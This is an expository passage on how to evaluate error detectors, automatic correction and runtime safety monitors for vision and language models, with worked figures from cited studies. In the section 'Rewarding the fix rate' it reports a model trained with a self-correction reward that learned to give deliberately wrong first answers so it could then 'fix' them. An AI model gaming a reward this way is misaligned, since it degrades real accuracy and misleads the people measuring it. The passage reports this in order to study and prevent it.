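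Real vision-language models can overlap even more in their errors. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) compared 17 of them from eight families on 20,001 questions about images. A family is a group of models with a similar design and training, such as Qwen2.5-VL. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. In the running example, a checker with those correlations would repeat about 70% of the base model's errors if it came from the same family and about 57% if it came from another. These percentages are rough because Bugaud correlated graded scores and the models differed in accuracy. Still, they suggest that using a checker from another family reduces the overlap only a little.

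Adding checkers helps less than it would if they were independent. Bugaud uses a formula in which *n* models with an average correlation *ρ* are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, so five models with a correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to 1.4. A separate calculation from the whole table of correlations gives 2.9 independent models for all 17.

Bugaud's figures also show how well a vote of all 17 models, weighted by each model's accuracy, could detect the best model's errors. The best model was wrong on 8.2% of the questions, and the vote was right on about a quarter of those. A detector that flags the best model's answer when it differs from the vote would catch at least that quarter, and more if the two sometimes give different wrong answers. It would also raise false alarms on the 2.5% of all questions where the best model was right and the vote was wrong.

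Comparing two models' answers cannot reveal an error when both give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured how often this happens in a multiple-choice test of text models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap, so the 87% is the clearer evidence of shared mistakes.

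*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives six examples in which three separately trained vision-language models confidently gave the same wrong answer, and the answer hardly depended on the image. The researchers picked the examples for this reason, so the examples can't show how common such errors are. Checking a model's confidence or comparing its answer with a second model's would not flag these errors, but a detector that measures how much the answer changes when part of the image changes could.

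Wrong reference labels inflate all these measures of overlap. If two models both give the right answer but the label is wrong, the evaluator will count a shared error. Guo found that most of the ImageNet images missed by all 66 classifiers had wrong labels, which suggests that this effect can be large. Reviewers should recheck the shared errors before attributing them to the checker.

The same table works for a critic that only judges answers. The evaluator first has the critic answer the questions, then compares its detection recall on the questions it got right with its recall on those it got wrong. Much lower recall on the second group indicates a shared blind spot.

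### Errors that survive a second query

An easy way to check an output is to ask the base model again, with the image slightly altered or the question reworded, and flag the output if the answer changes. This can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. In one test by Cui and colleagues, between 21% and 48% of wrong boxes, depending on the model, stayed in place under all seven altered views of the image. They also cite findings that, in text models, such errors do not become rarer as models get larger and are also harder for trained probes to detect.

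An evaluator can measure this weakness in any detector by querying the base model several times about each image and separating the errors that persist from the rest. Suppose 280 of the 800 errors in the running example persist.

| | Errors | Caught by the detector | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes at least once | 520 | 468 | 90% |
| Same wrong answer every time | 280 | 92 | 33% |
| All | 800 | 560 | 70% |

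Asking the model again would catch the 520 errors in the first row, a recall of 65%. Adding the detector would catch only 92 more, all persistent errors, for a combined recall of 76.5%. A different detector that caught 70% of the errors in each row would have the same overall recall, but it would catch 196 persistent errors, raising the combined recall to 89.5%. A team that already asks its model twice should therefore choose a detector by its recall on persistent errors, then count the false alarms from using both methods, because correct answers sometimes change too.

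Using more queries, or more varied ones, will leave fewer errors in the persistent group, so any report of recall on persistent errors should include the number and kind of queries used.

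## When a flag triggers an automatic correction

Instead of sending a flagged output to a reviewer, a system can query the base model again, pass the image to a second model, or replace the label by a rule. The final accuracy then depends on both the detector and the repair, so it doesn't show by itself which of them needs work. Even a good detector flags some correct outputs, and the repair can make those wrong.

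The evaluator therefore measures the correction separately. The fix rate *a* is the share of flagged wrong outputs that the correction makes right. The break rate *b* is the share of flagged correct outputs that it makes wrong.

### The precision a correction needs

Suppose the running example has a fix rate of 60% and a break rate of 15%. The correction fixes 336 of the 560 errors caught and breaks 66 of the 440 correct outputs flagged by mistake. The net gain of 270 correct outputs raises accuracy from 92% to 94.7%. Of the 530 errors that remain, the detector missed 240, and the correction failed to fix 224 and introduced 66. Among the 1,000 flagged outputs, 29% are wrong after correction, compared with 2.7% of the unflagged ones, so users should trust a corrected output less than one the detector accepted.

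If *d* is the detection precision, a flagged output is wrong with probability *d* and correct with probability 1 − *d*. Correction raises accuracy when *da* is greater than (1 − *d*)*b*, which is the same as

$$d > \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Here the break-even precision is 0.15/0.75, or 20%, and the detector's precision of 56% is well above it. With *e* as the error rate, *r* as the detection recall and *f* as the false alarm rate, the change in accuracy is

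$$\Delta = e\,r\,a - (1-e)\,f\,b$$

*The Calibration Floor* (2026), a study of language models that revise their own answers, uses the same formula and calls the two rates repair and damage.

If the error rate falls to 2%, detection precision falls to 23%, just above break-even. The correction then fixes 84 outputs and breaks 70, a net gain of about 14 images in 10,000. The earlier formula for comparing two detectors on the same images gives a 95% interval of −11 to 38 for this gain, so a test on 10,000 images could not show that the correction helps. The correction would lower accuracy if the error rate fell below about 1.7%.

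Applying the same correction to all 10,000 outputs, without a detector, would leave 320 of the 800 errors unfixed and break 1,380 correct outputs, raising the error rate from 8% to 17%.

The evaluator should measure how often correction fixes wrong outputs and how often it breaks correct ones, using outputs flagged at the threshold the system will use. The base model was often unsure about the correct outputs that a detector flags, and a second attempt may break these more often than correct outputs in general. *The Calibration Floor* therefore treats both rates as functions of the threshold.

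The fix rate can also include answers that were right the first time. If a model gives the right answer in a format the scoring program can't read, the program counts an error, and a second attempt in the right format looks like a fix. *The Calibration Floor* warns that such format repair can pass for self-correction in small and medium-sized models, and it separates the two kinds of gain. The evaluator can do the same by checking, for each apparent fix, whether the content of the first answer was already correct.

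If a detector always gives the same verdict on the same output, repeating the correction can't bring the running example's error rate below 2.4%, however good the repair, because the detector misses the same 240 errors in every round. The formula above implies that the error rate would settle at about 1.7% if the two rates stayed the same in every round. *Correction and Corruption* (2026), which also measures these rates separately, cites work by Liu and Meng that uses them to model repeated revision.

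### Rules that erase and replace labels

Error detecting and correcting rules separate detection from repair. Shakarian and colleagues give the example of a model that labels cars by make and country. If the model labels a car both "toyota" and "us", a detection rule removes "toyota", and a correction rule may then assign "dodge". People choose the possible conditions, such as the presence of the label "us", and an algorithm learns from data which ones to use in the rules.

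Withdrawing labels raises precision and lowers recall. The first section gave Shakarian and colleagues' identity for precision, which rises from 92% to 97.3% in the running example. Their theorem on recall uses the same symbols, with *φ* as the share of labels withdrawn, *P* as the base precision and *R* as the base recall:

$$R - R_{\text{after}} = (1-d)\,\varphi\,\frac{R}{P}$$

(1 − *d*)*φ* is the share of all labels that were correct but withdrawn, here 0.44 × 0.1, or 4.4%. Dividing by *P* gives the share of correct labels that were withdrawn, 4.8%, so a base recall of 90% would fall to 85.7%. Neither result assumes that the condition is independent of the model's errors.

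A correction rule is meant to recover the lost recall, but relabelling is much harder than detection. When each image has one right label, a rule that always replaces the label breaks every correct output that is flagged. This 100% break rate makes the break-even precision 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the fix rate. With a fix rate of 60%, the detector would need a precision of 62.5% to break even. At 56% precision, relabelling fixes 336 outputs and breaks 440, and accuracy falls from 92% to 91%. The same detector and fix rate were very useful when the correction could leave a label unchanged.

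Shakarian and colleagues explain why a flagged label may have no better replacement. A well-trained classifier chooses the class it finds most probable. When a detection rule's condition holds, that class is right less often than usual, but the next most probable class may be right even less often. Suppose the model's label is right in 40% of the flagged cases and each of four other labels is right in 15%. Flags are then correct 60% of the time, but replacing the model's label with any one of the others throughout lowers accuracy on these images from 40% to 15%. The system needs a further condition or another model to determine which label is right for each image.

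They also prove that precision for a class falls if the outputs relabelled to it are right less often than the model's existing labels for that class. Overall accuracy doesn't necessarily fall. If existing "dodge" labels are right 92% of the time and relabelled ones 80%, precision for "dodge" falls, but relabelling still gives the right answer for most of the cars involved. An evaluator should therefore report overall accuracy alongside the precision of each class.

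Results with such rules are mixed. Wei and colleagues report that the rules improved on the best existing model for classifying movement trajectories. Shakarian and colleagues report that correction improved recall less on that task, which has five classes, than in a time-series study where the rules combined several models. Their impression is that detection is easier than correction, though they call this anecdotal.

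Kricheli and colleagues avoided relabelling in their vision study. They trained a new version of the classifier with a penalty for breaking the learned rules about which fine and coarse labels can't go together.

| | Military vehicles | ImageNet, 50 classes | OpenImage, 36 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the error detector | 84.1% | 84.3% | 66.6% |
| Accuracy of fine labels, before → after | 54.4% → 62.4% | 85.8% → 86.3% | 57.7% → 60.1% |
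| Accuracy of coarse labels, before → after | 77.2% → 82.2% | 93.5% → 93.6% | 90.2% → 91.2% |
| Outputs with contradictory labels, before → after | 126 → 87 of 1,621 | 25 → 22 of 2,100 | 362 → 208 of 12,002 |

Accuracy improved on all three collections, but on ImageNet the gain was about 11 more correct fine labels and one more correct coarse label. The detector's balanced accuracy was almost the same on ImageNet as on the military vehicles, but retraining reduced the number of wrong fine labels by 4% on ImageNet and 18% on the military vehicles. A good detection score therefore did not guarantee a useful correction. One likely reason for the small gain on ImageNet is that it had few contradictions for the constraints to remove.

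Retraining also changes outputs that the detector never flagged, so these figures don't give a fix rate or a break rate. The evaluator could compare the old and new models image by image and count how many outputs became right and how many became wrong. The detector also needs retesting, because the new model makes different mistakes.

### VISCO and its correction gain

A vision-language model can be given a written critique of an answer and asked to improve the answer. *VISCO*, by Wu and colleagues, was an early benchmark for this. It has 1,645 answers to questions about images, 502 wrong and 1,143 right. *VISCO* tested 24 models, nearly all now superseded, but it is still a useful example because it measures the quality of a critique separately from a model's ability to act on it.

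Wu and colleagues calculate two ratios. The positive correction ratio is the share of all wrong answers that become right, and the negative correction ratio is the share of all right answers that become wrong. If the system changes only flagged answers, the first ratio equals *ra* and the second equals *fb*. Both ratios therefore depend on the repair as well as the detector. The main score, correction gain, is the positive ratio minus the negative one.

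Each model corrected the answers twice, once using critiques written by people and once using its own. The table shows the correction gain, in percentage points, for some of the larger models.

| | Human critique | Model's own critique |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.2 | 28.8 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 73.7 | 25.6 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 78.0 | 24.9 |
| InternVL2-76B | 72.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 66.4 | 4.4 |
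| Molmo-72B | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 31.5 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-OV-72B | 33.4 | −10.2 |

A human critique identifies the wrong answers and explains the mistakes, so these models had a perfect detector and a lot of help with the repair. The best of them could fix about three quarters of the errors. When the models used their own critiques, the gain was much smaller, and it was negative for nine of the 23 models with a correction score. Wu and colleagues conclude that critique is the bottleneck.

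When *VISCO* tested whether models could correct answers using their own critiques, the answers came from seven models, and most of the models tested were correcting answers that another model had written. This may have made the task easier. *ESC* (2026), a paper on self-correction in vision-language models, summarises evidence that models can correct errors presented to them but struggle to correct their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this weakness the self-correction blind spot. A developer who wants to know whether a model can correct its own mistakes should therefore test it on answers it got wrong itself.

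Correction gain does not measure the change in accuracy, because it gives both ratios the same weight. Accuracy weights the positive ratio by the error rate and the negative ratio by the share of right answers:

$$\Delta = e \times \text{positive ratio} - (1-e) \times \text{negative ratio}$$

If half the answers are wrong, this is exactly half the correction gain. At any other error rate, one measure can show that the correction helped when the other does not. In the running example, the positive ratio is 336/800, or 42%, and the negative ratio is 66/9,200, or 0.7%.

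| Error rate | Correction gain | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.3 points | +20.6 points |
| 8% | 41.3 points | +2.7 points |
| 2% | 41.3 points | +0.14 points |
| 1% | 41.3 points | −0.29 points |

In *VISCO*, 30.5% of the answers are wrong, so accuracy rises only if the positive ratio is at least 2.3 times the negative one. All nine models with a negative gain must have lost accuracy. DeepSeek-VL-7B had the worst gain, −17.9 points, which implies that its accuracy fell by at least 12 points. Some models with a small positive gain may have lost accuracy too. Molmo-72B lost accuracy if it changed more than about 1.1% of the right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4o's gain of 28.8 points means its accuracy rose by at most 8.8 points.

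Many of the weak critiques failed because the models accepted too many answers or steps as correct. LLaVA-v1.6-34B judged only 5.7% of those it checked to be incorrect. The models were also worse at finding the base model's perception mistakes than its reasoning mistakes. Wu and colleagues' remedy, LookBack, breaks each reasoning step into simple claims, turns each claim into a question about the image, and has the critiquing model answer these questions before it writes its critique.

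| Correction gain with the model's own critique | Ordinary critique | LookBack |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 5.5 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 6.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 24.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 28.8 | 34.9 |

LookBack also made the models more critical. The share of inputs that InternVL2-8B judged incorrect rose from 13.7% to 32.0%. More flags give a system more chances to fix wrong answers but also to break right ones, and a table of correction gains doesn't show how much each of the two ratios changed. On a test set with fewer wrong answers than *VISCO*, the extra flags could break more answers than they fix.

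### Self-correction in newer models

Later benchmarks separate detection from correction in other ways. *MM-CRITIC* (2025) separately scores a model's verdict, written critique and correction, using data from a collection of more than 500 kinds of task. In *MMRefine*, Paik, Kim and Im (2025) distinguish six scenarios and six types of error, because accuracy before and after a correction does not show where the process failed. Any such benchmark needs right answers as well as wrong ones, as does a test of the detector alone.

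The simplest form of self-correction is to tell the model to think again. Ding, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation*, tried this with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers, by adding "Wait" after its first answer. Accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.9%. Of all answers, 0.3% changed from wrong to right (about 1.5% of the wrong ones) and 0.2% changed from right to wrong. When they added "Alternatively" instead, no wrong answer became right and accuracy fell to 79.5%. Neither word lowered accuracy much, but only because the model nearly always kept its first answer.

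One reason may be that the model doesn't really examine the image again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) found phrases suggesting reconsideration in 87% to 97% of the answers from the models it tested, but concluded that visual re-examination is largely an illusion. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) found that models tended to reuse their earlier text when the visual evidence changed before they reconsidered. Five Qwen models got better at updating their answers when the researchers blocked the new computation from drawing on the old reasoning. An evaluator can run a similar check by replacing the image after the first answer with one that has a different right answer. If the model repeats its old answer, its second look is of little use for correcting visual mistakes.

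Asking the model to start again without seeing its first answer avoids this problem but leaves others. In the earlier example of errors that survive a second query, the detector caught 560 errors, and the model gave the same wrong answer every time on 92 of them. Asking again in the same way could therefore fix at most 84% of the errors caught, and probably far fewer, because a changed answer can still be wrong.

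In *When to Rethink* (2026), a judge model from the InternVL3 family decides whether each answer from the base model, Qwen2.5-VL with 3 or 7 billion parameters, is acceptable. If not, the base model answers again. This raised accuracy on three benchmarks, and stronger judges raised it more. Because the repair step is the same for every judge, comparing judges shows the benefit of better detection. But a strong judge might have answered the questions better than the base model did, so the evaluator should also report the judge's own accuracy on them.

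The most complete recent figures for fixes and breaks come from tasks without images. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five language models criticise and revise all their answers. This is equivalent to flagging every answer, so detection precision equals the error rate, and revision helps only if the error rate is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). The table shows this for multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. The fix rate, break rate and break-even point are calculated from the published shares.

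| | Error rate before | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even error rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 72% | 12% | 35% | 75% | −1.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 61% | 11% | 8% | 42% | +3.8 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 27% | 23% | 46% | +5.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 16% | 25% | 3% | 12% | +1.1 points |

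Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained accuracy despite its low error rate because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed almost as large a share of its errors but made more than a third of its right answers wrong. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large, even a detector slightly better than random would have turned the accuracy loss into a gain, provided the models fixed wrong answers and ruined right ones at the same rates among flagged answers as among all answers.

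Stav and colleagues found much larger gains on problems where a model can check its own answer. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which is hard to do but easy to verify. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average and changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. Across the kinds of BBEH problem, gains also tended to be larger where two judge models had rated the answers easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Some vision tasks allow this kind of check, though others, such as naming the bird in a photograph, do not. For example, a program can add up the prices in a transcribed receipt and compare the result with the total.

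They also describe a warning sign that requires no labels, which is a correction step that changes nearly every output it receives. Such a step is probably replacing good outputs as well as bad ones. In a word game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first choice in about 99% of turns and its score fell. In the running example, the correction changes at least 402 of the 1,000 flagged outputs, the 336 it fixes and the 66 it breaks. If it changed 990, someone should check a sample of the changes.

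### Rewarding the fix rate

Training a model to correct itself can raise its fix rate without making it more accurate. Ding and colleagues tested a reward that gave 1 point for a wrong first answer followed by a right one, and 0.75 if both were right. After about 200 training steps, the model began giving wrong first answers even when its reasoning was correct, then correcting them. This would have given it a high fix rate, although its reasoning got worse.

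To prevent this, they first trained only the second answer, treating the first as fixed text, and later trained both together. They also took eight attempts at each question and paired every first answer with every second answer. The resulting 64 pairs included many more examples of a wrong answer followed by a right one. The final model, Octopus-8B, scored an average of 9.5 points higher than the starting model over seven benchmarks. The best comparison model, trained without the new method, was only 1.0 point behind, so most of that gain would have come from reinforcement learning anyway.

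The fix rates of two systems are comparable only if both start from the same first answers. If training has changed the first answers, the evaluator should compare the system's final accuracy with that of the original model and with that of a model trained for as long without a correction step.

### Repairs that use the detector's own score

In FailSAE, Ma and colleagues also use the error detector to guide the repair. Their first method handles patch attacks, which place a small pattern on part of an image to fool the base model. When the detector labels an output as an error caused by an attack, the program slides a rectangular mask over the image. If covering a region raises the detector's confidence that the output is correct to above 0.85, the program treats that region as the patch, leaves it covered and has CLIP classify the image again. Ma and colleagues report that this recovered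 81.2% of the failures caused by patch attacks on ImageNet.

They do not report how many correct outputs the procedure broke. The detector will label some ordinary images as attacked, and the mask may then cover the object that CLIP had recognised. Suppose patch attacks caused 100 of the 800 errors in the running example. Repairing 81 of these would bring no net gain if the procedure also broke 81 of the 9,200 correct outputs, or 0.9%. An evaluator would measure this by running the whole procedure on images that CLIP classifies correctly, with and without patches, and counting the outputs that change.

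It is also unclear whether the 81.2% refers to all failures caused by patch attacks or only to those the detector recognised. If it refers only to recognised failures, it is a fix rate, and the procedure would repair a smaller share of all failures caused by patch attacks. For example, if the detector recognised 70% of them, the procedure would repair 57%.

The second method switches off CLIP's internal features associated with the suspected wrong class, has CLIP classify the image again, and repeats this until the detector accepts the result. Ma and colleagues show one example, in which the label changed from "automobile" to "truck", and give no success rate.

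Repeating a repair until the detector accepts the output makes that acceptance much weaker evidence that the output is correct. If a detector has a recall of 70% and its misses are independent, it has a 66% chance of accepting at least one of three wrong labels checked in turn, and the system would stop at the first one accepted. The evaluator therefore needs reference labels, or a second detector that played no part in the repair, to measure how often the loop ends in the right answer.

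## What missed errors and false alarms cost the whole system

In many systems a flag stops a machine, hands control to a simpler fallback, or calls a person, rather than triggering an automatic correction. A missed error lets the system act on a wrong output, and a false alarm interrupts work that was going well. The evaluator has to weigh these two harms against each other.

### When a flag is worth its cost

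Let *m* be the cost of a missed error and *c* the cost of a false alarm, in the same unit, such as money or minutes of lost work. Suppose an output has a probability *p* of being wrong. Accepting it costs *pm* on average, because the harm occurs only if the output is wrong. Flagging it costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, because the interruption is wasted only if the output is correct. Flagging is cheaper when *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

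$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}$$

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging an output is a 1/21 chance of error, or about 4.8%. The detector should then flag even an output that is 95% likely to be correct.

This rule assumes that catching an error costs nothing. If reviewing a flag costs *k*, whether or not the flag is correct, and the reviewer fixes every flagged error, the rule becomes *p* > *k*/*m*.

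Both versions need suspicion scores that are calibrated probabilities. If the scores aren't calibrated, the evaluator can add up the costs on labelled outputs at each threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. The table shows the results of this method for the 10,000 outputs of the running example, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1. The second detector is the invented one from the discussion of balanced accuracy, with a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 24.8%.

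| | Missed errors | False alarms | Total cost, *m* = 5 | Total cost, *m* = 20 | Total cost, *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 800 | 0 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| First detector | 240 | 440 | 1,640 | 5,240 | 24,440 |
| Second detector | 80 | 2,280 | 2,680 | 3,880 | 10,280 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,200 | 9,200 | 9,200 | 9,200 |

The first detector is cheapest when a missed error costs 5, and the second is cheapest when a missed error costs 20. When a missed error costs 100, flagging everything is cheapest, which means doing without the base model. A team that doesn't know its exact costs can often still tell which of these ranges they fall in.

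The two detectors cost the same when *m* is 11.5 times *c*, because they have the same balanced accuracy and balanced accuracy implies that cost ratio at an error rate of 8%. Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 also implies a cost ratio. The 31% threshold calculated earlier is right only if a missed error costs about 2.2 times as much as a false alarm.

### Costs that differ by type of error

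With a single value of *m*, all errors count as equally harmful. Detectors A and B from the earlier comparison each flag 1,000 outputs, but they miss different types of error.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed confusions of similar classes | 50 | 10 |
| Missed errors on blurred or small objects | 100 | 102 |
| Missed errors on rare classes | 90 | 96 |
| False alarms | 440 | 408 |
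| Total cost if every missed error costs 10 | 2,840 | 2,488 |
| Total cost if the three types cost 2, 10 and 100 | 10,540 | 11,048 |

B has the lower total cost if all errors cost the same, and A does if errors on rare classes have a high enough cost. With the other costs in the last row unchanged, A becomes the better choice once a rare-class error costs more than about 15. The choice depends on a difference of only six errors, which could be due to chance.

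The rule for a single output also changes. If *pₖ* is the probability of an error of type *k* and *mₖ* is its cost, the detector should flag when

$$\sum_k p_k m_k > (1-p)\,c$$

With the costs in the last row, a detector should flag an output with a 2% chance of a rare-class error and no other risk, because the expected cost of missing the error (2) is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm (0.98). It should not flag an output with a 20% chance of a confusion between similar classes, because there the expected cost of a miss (0.4) is less than that of a false alarm (0.8). A detector that gives only one overall probability of error would wrongly rank the second output above the first.

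People also judge errors partly by their consequences. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants gave a system lower ratings both when the people it missed were in danger and when they were easy to see. Such ratings are therefore a poor substitute for analyzing the actual harm.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) reports two tests of monitors on road images. The first counted every object the vision model missed. The second counted only hazardous misses, meaning missed objects in the region ahead of the car, where a collision could follow. A neural network monitor caught about 7% of all misses but 85% of the hazardous ones, the highest share of any monitor. Its false alarms also rose from 5% to 77% of the images, so the researchers had presumably retrained it for the second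 test. Their own monitor, which uses fuzzy rules, raised false alarms on only 3% of the images in the second test but caught no hazardous misses.

The published shares imply that the test contained only about 13 hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Even a hazardous miss may do no harm if it lasts for only one frame. In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, a tracker loses a stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash requires five more misses. Guerin and colleagues proposed three measures that can account for such delayed consequences.

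They give the system a safety reward and a mission reward at each moment. In a driving test, a collision might lower the safety reward, and the car might earn a mission reward for as long as it keeps moving. The safety return *S* of an output is the sum of the safety rewards that follow it, and the mission return *M* is the sum of the mission rewards. Averaged over the test set, the three measures are

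$$\text{safety gain} = S_{\text{with detector}} - S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = S_{\text{perfect base model}} - S_{\text{with detector}}$$

$$\text{availability cost} = M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with detector}}$$

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the base model on its own.

If all errors are equally harmful and each output is treated separately, the measures depend only on the error rate *e*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*. The safety return is 0 for a missed error and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. Safety gain is then *er*, residual hazard is *e*(1 − *r*) and availability cost is (1 − *e*)*f*. In the running example these are 5.6%, 2.4% and 4.4%. Dividing the first two by *e* gives the recall (70%) and the miss rate (30%), and dividing the third by 1 − *e* gives the false alarm rate (4.8%). The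 average cost per output is *m* times the residual hazard plus *c* times the availability cost, where *m* is the cost of a missed error and *c* is the cost of a false alarm.

Guerin and colleagues used this simple scoring for the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, but they warn that it doesn't account for how the system uses an output. For a car that reads road signs, mistaking a speed limit of 30 for 20 is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit of 30.

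### When one flag ends the run

Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency brake to show how far the two kinds of scoring can differ. In each run, the car drives along a city street until a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. The brake stops the car if an object detection model reports a pedestrian in the zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image contrast falls too low or if the model's boxes change implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran 53 simulations of up to 220 frames, with disturbances such as smoke, rain, sun flare and noise.

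| | Scored on detection errors | Scored on accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | 0.187 | 0.075 |
| Residual hazard | 0.060 | 0.075 |
| Availability cost | 0.065 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks good when scored on detection errors, with a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of about 9%, but much worse when scored on accidents. Without it, eight of the 53 runs (about 15%) would have ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of these collisions but reduced the car's availability by 80%.

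The availability cost is so high because a flag ends the run. When scoring detection errors, Guerin and colleagues count each false alarm as one lost frame, but in the simulation the car stops at the first flag and earns no mission reward for the remaining frames. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 9% per frame would stop the car after about a dozen frames on average. Correct flags stop it too, even if the error is harmless, such as an overlooked pedestrian far from the road. In all, the monitor flagged about a quarter of the frames. These flags clustered in the runs with the worst images, which probably kept the loss from being higher.

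The same flags would reduce the car's availability far less if it slowed down and drove on once the images improved. Availability cost therefore depends on both the monitor and the system's reaction to it, and an evaluator who changes the reaction has to measure it again. The safety gain also depends on the reaction. The simulated car stops instantly, but a real one needs time to brake, so the same flags might prevent fewer accidents.

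Offline tests, which use stored images, can fail to show how missed errors and false alarms affect the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulation exposed several safety violations that offline tests had not.

### When the fallback is dangerous too

In the cost rule, a false alarm is often only an inconvenience, but sometimes it creates a danger. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the usual fallbacks for a self-driving car carry this risk. Handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when a fast reaction is needed, and emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway.

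Guerin and colleagues studied a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A segmentation model labels a low-resolution image of the ground and proposes circular landing zones that seem free of roads and buildings. A monitor then examines each zone at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds even one forbidden pixel. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

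The test used 70 aerial images and five altered versions of each. When the researchers scored the monitor on rejecting unsafe zones, it had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195. These add up to one, so they are evidently shares of the unsafe zones, which means the monitor's recall was about 80%. When they compared the zones the drone finally chose with and without the monitor, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard.

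The first score does not count false alarms. A false alarm that rejects a good landing zone may leave the drone with a worse one or none, and Guerin and colleagues note that the safety gain can then be negative. They did not report an availability cost because safety is the only aim of an emergency landing.

Suppose the drone has only one landing zone left, with a probability *p* of being unsafe, and its parachute has a probability *q* of coming down somewhere unsafe. If both outcomes are equally harmful, the drone should reject the zone and use the parachute only when *p* is greater than *q*. For example, if the parachute has a 30% chance of landing on a road or a building, a zone with a 20% chance of being unsafe is still the better choice. A detector that rejected every zone with more than a 5% chance of being unsafe would reject this one and make the landing more dangerous.

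### Three monitors for landing an aircraft

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three measures to test whether several kinds of monitor work better together. The base model finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle are within the system's design range. The second flags images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. The third flags boxes for which the model's internal features differ from those of correct detections in training.

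The test set has 2,212 synthetic images, each with one runway. With a strict IoU cut-off of 0.7, the model got 20.2% of them wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight conditions | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
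| Model features | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the images on which the model failed, at an availability cost of 0.31. Their combined safety gain is almost the sum of their separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. But the gains of three random monitors that flagged as many images would also add up in this way, and those monitors would together catch about 42% of the errors. The first two monitors do little better than random flagging, since their recall is barely above their false alarm rate.

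Combining all three monitors does similarly poorly under the cost formula, where it is never the best option. The features monitor alone is best if a missed error is between about 1.7 and 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Between about 4 and 4.7 times, combining it with the flight-conditions monitor is best, and above that, rejecting every image is best. A missed error during a landing is surely more than five times as bad as a false alarm, so the formula would favor rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for use in safety-critical systems.

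This calculation somewhat undervalues the flight-conditions monitor. Engineers may want to reject images from outside the approved range even when the model is right about them. A landing also produces many images in succession, so losing a few may do little harm.

The researchers then added brightness changes, blur, fog and noise to the images and tested the two monitors that could respond to these changes. The table gives examples, again with recall and false alarm rate calculated from their figures.

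| Corruption | Images the model got wrong | Image properties: recall / false alarm rate | Model features: recall / false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | 28% | 85% / 80% | 23% / 12% |
| Fog, medium | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Defocus blur, severe | 62% | 100% / 100% | 21% / 40% |
| Gaussian noise, severe | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

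The image-properties monitor has a high safety gain on most corrupted images because it flags nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such images are rare in practice. Under the cost rule, rejecting a whole group of images is better than accepting them all when the model's error rate on them exceeds *c*/(*c* + *m*). That is easier to justify for severe noise, where the model fails on 82% of the images, than for medium fog, where it fails on about a quarter.

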